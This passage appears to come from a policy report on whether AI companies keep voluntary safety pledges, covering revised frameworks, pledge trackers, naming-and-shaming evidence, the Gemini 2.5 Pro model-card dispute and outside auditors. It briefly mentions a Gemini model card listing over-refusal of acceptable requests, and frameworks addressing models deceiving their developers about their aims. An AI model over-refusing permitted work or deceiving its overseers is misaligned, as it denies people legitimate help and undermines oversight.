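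The underlying argument is that a company which pauses alone falls behind less careful competitors and then has less influence over how safe the technology is. This free-rider problem is real, but it was just as real in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher capability levels, so it withdrew the promise when keeping it was about to become harder. Google similarly dropped its fact-checking commitments in Europe just before auditors were due to check them.

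Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but changed their minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards. Their main worries are that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work. They add that if regulation is the only solution to the free-rider problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

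Their defence is persuasive about the future but less so about the past. Many people had understood the pause as a firm commitment, and Anthropic did little to correct them. It benefited from appearing to have made a strict promise, while a footnote allowed it to do less.

The revision may have broken Anthropic's Seoul promise to the UK and South Korea. Anthropic published the change and explained it at length, as the promise requires. But under the new policy, it could report that the industry's risks were unacceptably high and still release a model. That is hard to reconcile with the promise not to deploy in the extreme case, unless the clause on evolving approaches covers it.

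Anthropic has kept revising its policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, five of them from 2026. The versions are public, so anyone can compare them, and frequent revision isn't a bad sign in itself. Less visible changes are more worrying. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

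### When safety cost a company something

Companies have also accepted costs for the sake of safety. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which include software that blocks dangerous requests about weapons. It applied them as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable, so the example shows that it would keep a moderately expensive promise, but not whether it would keep a very expensive one.

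OpenAI seems to have given up more to follow its own rules in 2026. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, the company paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, in August after researchers rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework. Some business customers lost access mid-task without warning. The framework requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches that level, so on this account OpenAI did what it had committed to do. The account is short and comes from a small news site, so it deserves some caution.

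Even if the account is right, the pause is weak evidence that the Seoul pledge works. OpenAI had published its framework five months before the summit, so it might have stopped the run even if it had made no promise to the UK or South Korea.

### When the government that received the promise leaves office

The companies intended to keep the 2023 commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, with no expiry date linked to President Biden's term. White House (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action", and Biden followed them with an executive order on AI that October. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a comparable law. The commitments therefore still stand on their own terms, though a company might argue that newer state laws have replaced some of them.

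In practice, the 2023 commitments lost most of their force. The officials who had negotiated them left, and the text is now on an archived website. A new administration has little reason to defend its predecessor's agreement. In the model from the first section, q fell, meaning that a breach of a promise to Biden became less likely to lead to a new law under Trump. Six companies signed Trump's new accord in September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Five of them had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign in 2023, are not among the six.

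A pledge can survive a change of government. British voters replaced the Conservative government with a Labour one in July 2024, about six weeks after the Seoul summit. The new government kept the agreement and added four companies to it in February 2025, according to the update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This was easy to do because the two parties disagreed little on the subject.

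A promise made to several governments has some protection if one of them loses interest. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and seven others still have largely the same commitments to the UK and South Korea as they made to the White House. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability did not sign in Seoul. If one of these six companies stopped keeping its 2023 promises, the only government with a clear reason to complain would be an American administration that never asked for those promises.

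## How do tracker projects decide whether a pledge was kept?

When the White House collected its eight AI commitments in 2023, it set up no system for checking them. Researchers and campaign groups have tried to do this with trackers. To score a company, they have to turn loosely worded promises into questions with definite answers, choose what counts as evidence, and decide how to score a company that has published nothing. These choices can change a company's score a lot.

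The most detailed attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang of Brown University and three colleagues at Harvard and Stanford. They scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments, using what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024.

### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

Wang's team broke each commitment into yes-or-no questions called indicators. The seventh commitment, for example, in which companies promise "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", became four indicators. The other commitments became between two and seven each, for a total of 30. Scoring 16 companies on every indicator required 480 judgements.

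The wording of a pledge is rarely enough to decide whether a company kept it, because people can disagree about what it means to "empower" a team. The researchers therefore wrote a test for each indicator. To earn the point on trust and safety, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that it had enough resources or authority to deal with risks. The researchers refined these tests as they found points of disagreement. This was sensible, but it means that companies were judged by a standard they had not seen when they signed.

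For indicators about a particular model, the researchers used the company's flagship at the end of 2024. They chose o1 for OpenAI and Gemini 1.0 for Google, although Google had released newer Gemini models by then.

The evidence came from blog posts, technical reports and company policies, plus an automated search for more documents. Only material released by the company itself counted, not leaks, news reports or outside analysis, so each company could influence its own score by choosing what to publish.

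Two of the four researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 and settled on final scores. The paper describes the initial match as substantial agreement, which is a little generous. Two people awarding points at random, at the same rate as in the final scores, would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

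### How OpenAI scored 83.3%

OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 points.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|
| Attacking its own models to find dangers | 3 of 3 |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 of 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 |
| Publishing reports on models | 5 of 7 |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 |
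| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 |
| **Total** | **25 of 30** |

Companies lost some points over fine distinctions. They had promised to help citizens understand AI's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact". OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but its description covered only capabilities, so OpenAI got no point for it. No other company got a point on that indicator either.

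Every indicator counts equally, so the commitment on publishing reports, which has seven indicators, carries three and a half times the weight of the one on rewarding outsiders, which has two. If each commitment counted equally instead, OpenAI's score would rise to 85%, Microsoft would overtake Google, and the average score would drop from 53% to 49%. Neither method is clearly better, because the companies never said which promises mattered most.

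### Who scored well

The average score was 53.3%, or 256 of 480 points. (The average is given as 52% in the online abstract of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and 54% in the conference version, but the full grid of scores adds up to 256.) Apple came last with 13.3%. It signed in July 2024, so it had only five months to publish anything before the cut-off.

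The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better. Signing early probably doesn't explain the gap, since six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the later group's average.

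Forum members averaged 74.4%, and the other companies averaged 40.7%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring method, because membership alone earned a company two points for sharing information, worth 6.7 percentage points.

### Why the security score is both 17% and 22.9%

The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average. Its three indicators were whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect disloyal staff, and whether it limits access to people who need it. Together, the 16 companies could earn up to 48 points.

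Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google earned one each. The total is 8 of 48 points, or 17%, which matches the paper's abstract. The results section instead gives 22.9%, or 11 of 48.

The three extra points belong to Palantir. Its scoring sheet gives it full marks because, as far as the researchers know, Palantir doesn't develop frontier models and so has no such weights to protect. But the introduction lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero. Even the passage with the 22.9% figure reports 11 zeros and no full marks, which is only true if Palantir scored zero. Palantir's overall score is also inconsistent, at 36.7% in the text and 46.7% in the grid.

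The researchers seem to have changed how they treated Palantir without updating every passage. Neither figure for the commitment is evidence about Palantir's security. Leaving the company out gives 8 of 45, or 17.8%, which seems the fairest summary. The commitment ranks last whichever figure one uses.

### What a zero means

A zero can mean that a company's documents fell short of the test or that the researchers found no relevant documents, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have excellent security, publish nothing about it and score zero.

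OpenAI scored zero for detecting disloyal staff, though it may have had a programme for this or been building one. The scoring sheet records no evidence, but cites a 2024 article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Under the study's rules, an outside article was not enough to earn the point.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without showing it, and that publishing every detail of a security system could help attackers. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises in public and have said they support transparency. They also point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests the others could safely say more.

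That is a good argument for more disclosure, but silence still isn't evidence of a breach. The 17% is best read as a measure of how much companies publish about their security, not of how much they have done of what they promised.

A point doesn't prove much more than a zero does, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

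However, the researchers rejected some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers were looking for companies to share information that wasn't already public. Meta earned points on that commitment for its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, but not for its published material. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but got no point for them because it hadn't said whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

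### Points for promises that don't apply

Watermarking had the highest average score, at 92.2%, partly because half of the companies have flagship models that don't produce audio or images. The researchers gave these companies all four watermarking points by default. A company that made only text models and published nothing would have scored four points out of 30, or 13.3%. Apple got the same total, though it makes image models and received no points for watermarking.

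Removing the promises that don't apply would be fairer. Anthropic would then have 20 of 26 points, or 77%, instead of 80%. Palantir would fall much further, from 14 of 30 (47%) to 7 of 23 (30%), because it received half of its points by default for promises that don't apply to it. The paper reports this effect for watermarking. Among companies that make audio or images, the average watermarking score was still about 84%, higher than for any other commitment.

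The scoring can also be too harsh. In the fourth commitment, companies promised either to set up rewards for people who report flaws in AI systems or to include those systems in an existing reward scheme. The scoring treats each option as a separate indicator, so a company that did only one got half marks for a promise it had arguably kept in full. This happened to Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta. If either option were enough, the average score for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%.

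None of this changes the broad ranking much. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft lead on any reasonable count, and Apple trails. But a difference of three or four points between two companies means very little, because a single judgement can shift a score by that much.

### No baseline

The scores don't show whether signing changed what any company did. All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, because a company that sells a model has to tell customers what it is good for. The automated search covered everything since the start of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did before it signed.

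AI trackers have nothing like the emissions records that let researchers compare chemical companies inside and outside a programme. They could get a rough baseline by scoring some companies that never signed, or by scoring the signatories on documents from before July 2023. Wang's team did neither, but it recommends that companies explain what they did differently because of a pledge.

### What the researchers recommend

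Wang and colleagues have three recommendations for governments that collect pledges:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should name a specific goal and say what evidence would show that the company has met it.
- **Fit the promise to the company.** It makes little sense to ask a company that doesn't build models to protect its weights.
- **Make checking possible.** Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that sets out what they did about each commitment.

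The White House followed some of this advice in 2024, when it collected promises to fight sexual images made or shared without consent. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platforms. The researchers also praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each commitment next to what the company has done about it, though they don't treat the page as proof that the company has kept its commitments.

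The third recommendation matters most for trackers because the September 2026 accord lets companies keep their auditors' reports private. A tracker that relies on public documents would have very little evidence for judging whether the companies kept their pledges.

### Three other ways to score a company

Other tracker projects have made quite different choices. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which covers the 16 companies that originally signed the Seoul pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety in general.

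The last of the three concerns an accord that 20 technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. The accord contained eight voluntary pledges, including one to flag deepfakes. A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, assessed the results in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

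| | What it scores | Who grades | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Public disclosures on eight commitments, split into 30 indicators | Two researchers, with two more to settle disputes | The company gets a zero |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker (The Midas Project) | Safety frameworks, against the promise to publish one | The watchdog group itself | A missing framework is a broken promise |
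| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Safety practices in general, through 37 indicators | Seven outside experts | Each expert decides, and the Index leaves out some topics |
| Election accord review (Brennan Center) | Companies' own accounts of how they kept eight pledges | The institute itself | "Not met" for that source, though another source can make up for it |

The easiest companies for the Seoul tracker to judge are those that published nothing, because the promise was to publish a framework by a set date and anyone outside the company could see that it had missed the deadline. Judging the published frameworks was harder. The Midas Project found fault with some companies that had published one, but it also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with dealing specifically with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the danger that a model might deceive its developers about its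 aims. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, refers to the tracker.

The election review relied the most on companies' own accounts. The Brennan Center used their replies to a letter that Senator Mark Warner sent in May 2024, updates they could post on the accord's website that September, and replies to its own request in December. It assumed good faith and took the companies' written claims as true, without checking them against outside information. A company that exaggerated its work would therefore have done better than one that described the same work modestly.

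The Brennan Center could still give a company credit for its other statements if it did not answer a request. When one company ignored the December request, the Brennan Center marked all eight commitments as "not met" for that source. The overall result also counted what the company had said on other occasions, and it was four commitments met, three partly met and one not met. Wang's team likewise gave credit for any suitable document, wherever they found it.

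### Grading by experts

The AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades from A+ to F, and its graders have far more freedom than Wang's. The institute's staff collect evidence on each company and pass it to a panel of experts that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell. For the Summer 2026 edition, they collected evidence up to 3 June. Each expert grades some or all of six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades.

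In the Future of Life Institute's tracker, Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. This tracker has small errors too, such as listing OpenAI's overall grade as a C in the main table and a C+ in the text below it.

Experts can notice things a checklist misses, such as a framework that has all the right headings but gives no one the authority to stop a release. But outsiders can't retrace how the experts arrived at a grade. Wang's team published a reason for each of its 480 scores, so anyone who disagrees can change a score and recalculate the result. The Index publishes its evidence and some of the panel's comments, but keeps individual grades confidential.

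The two trackers also treat secrecy differently. Companies rarely say how they protect their model weights, so Wang's team gave most of them zeros, while the Future of Life Institute left the topic out because it couldn't assess their security. Leaving it out avoids marking down a company that may have good security, but it also means that a company with terrible security isn't marked down for it.

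To fill other gaps, the institute sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company filled in the survey, so not answering directly lowers its score and also leaves the experts with less information. xAI answered for earlier editions but not for this one, in which it fell from fourth place to seventh. It's hard to say how much the missing survey mattered, because the experts also had serious complaints about xAI's products and safety testing.

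Most of the Index doesn't measure whether companies kept their promises. Only one indicator directly covers the Seoul pledge, and none covers the White House commitments. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but no company had promised any government that it would endorse this. A low grade may therefore mean that a company broke a promise or that it never made one. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul pledge.

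News coverage can blur this difference. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. That finding is about pledges, but it comes from the experts' reading of the companies' frameworks, and the grades don't measure it. Anthropic got the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, even though one expert thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

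Trackers also differ in how they respond when a company rewrites its promise. Wang's team scored all the companies against the 2023 White House text, which no company can edit. A tracker that assesses the quality of a company's own framework has to decide whether to judge the current version, the original or the change between them.

Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in both the White House study and the Index, in opposite orders. That is some evidence that they do more than their rivals. But both trackers rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. Both trackers would probably overrate a company that was good at writing reports but bad at acting on them.

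### Which trackers are still running

A tracker that stops updating can't catch a company that breaks its promise later, and several have stopped or slowed down.

| Tracker | Latest position |
|---|---|
| White House study | Covers evidence up to December 2024 |
| Election accord review | Published once, in February 2025 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Main findings date from February 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims | Last updated in September 2025 |
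| SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks | Updated in July 2026 |
| AI Safety Index | Fourth edition in July 2026 |

The dates for the ratings by SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and for AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims come from the Future of Life Institute. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who examined the White House commitments after their first year, ran the last two projects alone, and a tracker that depends on one person can easily end when that person moves on. The Index is run by an organisation, which schedules two editions a year. Its questions are also fairly stable, with 35 of the 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition, so readers can follow a company over time.

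It is unclear how far the Midas Project has kept its tracker up to date. METR still maintains its list of safety frameworks under the Seoul pledge, including revised versions. The list shows which companies have published a framework and when it changed, but METR gives no grades, so readers have to work out for themselves whether a change broke a promise.

Current tracking is weakest for the White House commitments. They have been scored more thoroughly than any other AI pledge, but the scores describe companies as they were two years ago, and the two projects with updates in 2026 don't score those commitments one by one. Wang's team released its search scripts and all its sources, which another group could use to repeat the scoring. Most of the work would be reading hundreds of new company documents and deciding again what the promises meant.

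## Does naming and shaming change what companies do?

A poor score from a tracker harms a company only if someone reacts to it. Naming and shaming is meant to provoke that reaction and so raise the company's direct loss, L in the model from the first section. The best evidence that it works comes from employers that broke safety law and factories that had to disclose their pollution. None of this evidence concerns voluntary pledges, so it applies to AI companies only as far as their circumstances are similar.

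### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, can inspect only a tiny share of workplaces each year. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA didn't announce the threshold, so companies couldn't try to stay just below it.

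*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the threshold as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was supposed to get a press release. The paper looked at later inspections of other nearby workplaces in the same industry. If those workplaces had fewer violations after a fine just above the threshold than after one just below it, publicity is the likely cause.

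In Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points because the regional offices followed the rule unevenly. Workplaces within 5 km of the fined one had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection when the fine was above the threshold. If press releases account for the whole difference, each one led to about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection (0.45 / 0.26), a 73% fall from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.36. Johnson found no effect at made-up thresholds or on workplaces in other industries.

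The effect weakened with distance, to about 36% within 10 km and 30% within 50 km, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The estimate in the 2017 draft was 40 or more, but it counted only workplaces within 5 km. Counting a wider area probably explains most of the increase.

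The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. In the draft, crossing the threshold was associated with 47% fewer inspections prompted by deaths or serious accidents. But crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only about a quarter, so dividing the 47% by that increase in the same way would imply that each release prevented more accidents than would otherwise have happened, which is impossible.

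Two findings suggest that managers did not improve safety because the news reminded them that OSHA existed. Violations unrelated to the hazards in the press release fell at least as much as related ones. A release also led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection in areas with an above-median union presence, but had no detectable effect elsewhere. Johnson concludes that employers feared what their workers would do with the information. Customers can react too. According to Duke University, Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after an OSHA press release about it.

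### Pollution figures and share prices

The Toxics Release Inventory publishes every company's figures side by side, without accusing any company of wrongdoing. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) used an event study to examine the inventory's first publication, in June 1989. An event study compares a share's movement on a given day with the movement expected from the wider market. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

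Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information as Regulation* that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut emissions more than others in their industry, as one would expect if managers were responding to investors.

This interpretation has two problems. First, investors may have been reacting to expected fines and clean-up bills rather than to damage to the company's reputation. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, notes that several studies of other bad environmental news found no loss of reputation beyond such costs. Second, all the companies' figures came out on the same day, so investors' response to any other news about an industry that day would look like a reaction to the inventory.

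*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a US Census Bureau working paper on oil refineries, corrects for the shared date and finds no significant fall in share prices. Refineries became much cleaner, but mostly as a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants. The paper suggests that disclosure probably worked through state and local governments, which used the figures. If so, publicity worked mainly by raising q, the likelihood of regulation in the model.

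### Bad ratings and good ones

Environmental ratings resemble the AI trackers more closely, because private organisations issue them and companies are free to ignore them. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used a large agency's decision to rate more companies. Because the agency chose the timing, it is easier to separate the effect of a rating from a company's own plans. In the draft *Shamed and Able*, which covers more than 650 American companies, those with poor ratings improved most, particularly where improvement was cheap.

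Some of this improvement may be ordinary recovery, since a company that has an unusually bad year tends to look better the next year anyway. But ordinary recovery wouldn't readily explain why the cost of improving mattered.

Praise may make companies behave worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of ratings from the early 1990s in which companies with favourable ratings later performed worse. But Sharkey and Bromley, whose work appears in Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, found that companies responded to being rated whatever the rating was. It is therefore unclear how much companies are responding to shame and how much to knowing that someone is measuring them.

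### What shaming needs

These studies suggest that, to work, shaming needs a clear standard, facts that people can compare across companies, an audience able to punish the company, and repetition. No study tested all four together, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

OSHA inspectors had already cited the employer under a written regulation, so the newspaper was reporting an official finding and readers didn't have to decide whether the workplace was unsafe. The inventory listed pounds of each chemical, so companies could be compared. Cohen says many corporate environmental managers told him they watched competitors' disclosures closely to see how their own company ranked.

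The evidence is strongest for the idea that shaming works when its audience can punish the company. Johnson found that the same kind of press release had a large effect where unionized workers could bargain over it, and no detectable effect where workers couldn't.

Repetition matters because most of the benefit came from companies that OSHA had not yet named, which had to believe they could be next. A standing policy gives companies more reason to believe this than a single scandal does.

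### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and advertised that it beat its rivals on common benchmarks. It did not publish a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests. Within days, Google offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

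On 2 April Google told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a card when it launched the production version. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Its only table of safety results shows how five automated scores had changed since an older model. The card mentions tests under Google's safety framework but gives no results from them. The main safety limitations it lists are that the model refused some acceptable requests and could sound "preachy".

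Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On 28 April it added a 17-page document with results on dangerous capabilities. According to TIME, these results showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and the document mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report followed in late June.

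On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, asked the company to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- state which government agencies and other outsiders test each model, and when.

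Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul pledge. It said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model, but that it had given the institute access only after the release. It also told TIME that three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested the model.

Whether Google broke a promise is less clear than the letter suggests. The White House commitment had no deadline, so a report three weeks late could still satisfy its wording. The complaint about outside testers is stronger. In Seoul, companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Merely mentioning outside testers hardly does that, and when Fortune asked in April about outsiders' involvement, Google didn't answer.

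### Did the criticism change Google's practice?

Google published more after each round of criticism, but it had already announced some of what it published. In the first card, Google said that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", so Bankston's complaint the next day can't have been the original reason for the document of 28 April. Google had also promised the card two weeks in advance, though it was replying to a journalist who had asked where the card was.

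Google named its testers when TIME was preparing a story about the letter, having previously left the question of who they were unanswered. This was a small concession, but it is the best evidence that naming and shaming has an effect.

Google's later releases look better. The card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is dated 1 August 2025, four weeks before the letter, so the letter can't have prompted it. Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro on its launch day that November, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. According to Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026), Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October, with sections on independent outside testing.

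The criticism in spring 2025 may have contributed to this, but lawmakers in Europe and California were making some of this disclosure compulsory over the same period. Without a similar company that escaped criticism to compare, there is no good way to separate the effect of the criticism from that of the new laws.

The improvement may not be complete either. Kavukcuoglu announced the general release of Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November 2026 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026) and Gemini 4 Neon eight days later (*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed no card for either model. Google may have published the safety information elsewhere, so the missing cards don't establish a breach, but they are a reason to ask Google about it.

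### Other late or missing reports

OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 without a safety report and published one 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It refused to publish one for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that this was "not a frontier model". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, still cited that refusal in late August, months after critics first objected.

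xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. TIME reported on 29 August that the company had yet to publish any safety report, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August. If the card was public by then, the company was taking criticism for something it had already put right, and critics who miss a correction give other companies less reason to make one.

All these disputes were about publishing a document, which is easy, especially for a company that has already run the tests. Chatterji and Toffel's result suggests that shaming should work best in such cases. Shaming a company into delaying a profitable model would be much harder, and none of these cases involved a demand that large. Companies can also answer their critics without changing the conduct at issue, as chemical makers did with outside certification.

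### How AI pledges compare

| What shaming needs | OSHA's press releases | The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A clear standard | An inspector had found breaches of written regulations | Google and its critics disagreed about when a model counts as deployed |
| A comparable fact | The fine and the list of violations | The delay before a report is easy to compare, but the quality of the reports is not |
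| An audience able to punish | Workers with strong unions, and some customers | Journalists, campaigners and individual parliamentarians |
| Repetition | A standing policy, unevenly followed | Separate campaigns by whoever was interested |

The letter's weakest point was its audience. The letter threatened no penalty, and its signatories couldn't impose one by themselves. Parliament could pass a law, but the threat of legislation was weak. TIME noted reports from that February that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay closer to the Trump administration.

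Staff might be a better audience for public criticism. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study. But neither TIME nor Fortune reported any pressure from Google's employees in this dispute.

### Who gets shamed

Shaming companies for broken promises may discourage others from making them. A developer that never signed the Seoul pledge, such as DeepSeek, can publish nothing without being accused of breaking it, so a company deciding whether to sign may conclude that staying out is safer. OSHA's press releases don't create this problem because workplace safety law applies to employers whether or not they promised anything.

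Campaigners also treat signatories unevenly. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was concerned about other apparent violations and had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. Meta, another signatory, had published a similarly thin model card for Llama 4. Choosing a nearby target makes sense for a campaign with few resources, but it makes the amount of criticism a company gets a poor guide to how badly it behaved.

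One remedy is to judge every leading developer by the same questions, as the AI Safety Index does. This covers companies that did not sign the pledge, but it drops the accusation of a broken promise, which was much of what made the Gemini story newsworthy.

### Vague promises and repeated criticism

Shaming can also encourage companies to make vague promises. Google relied on the word "experimental" and OpenAI on "frontier", and in both cases the argument shifted from the missing report to what the word meant. A company that expects criticism therefore has a reason to sign the loosest text it can. The parliamentarians seem to have understood this, since their first two demands were for a definition and a timeline, neither of which Google gave in its statement to TIME and Fortune.

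Some evidence suggests that shaming becomes less effective with repetition. Johnson (2014), an early draft of the OSHA study, found that the effects weakened the longer a press release policy had been running. The 2017 draft found that the effect of a single press release on nearby workplaces lasted for at least three years. These findings can both be true because OSHA never announced its policy, so managers learned about the risk of bad publicity from the first local press release and already knew about it when later ones came out. If they had fixed the worst hazards by then, there was also less left to improve, which would be a success for the policy.

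Naming and shaming may lose its effect because companies learn that bad publicity does them little harm. Platforms' removal rates under the EU's hate speech code eventually fell even though the European Commission kept publishing them. An AI company that has published several reports late without losing customers or staff will probably worry less about the next complaint.

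## Can outside auditors and testers make a pledge hold?

Public criticism of AI companies has mostly been about things outsiders can see, such as a late report. An auditor can look inside the company, so they should be much more likely to find a hidden breach. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client.

### Who pays the auditor

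In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to commission a yearly audit and send it to the state regulator. Each plant picked and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that tested a different arrangement. Some plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements, a step called back-checking.

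An experiment in Gujarat changed how pollution auditors were assigned, paid and checked. Under the old system, auditors often reported that a plant met the legal limit when it didn't. Auditors under the new system were far less likely to do this, and the plants they visited cut their pollution. The experiment made all three changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could close a plant. Honest audits of a voluntary pledge might change less, because nobody has the power to act on them.

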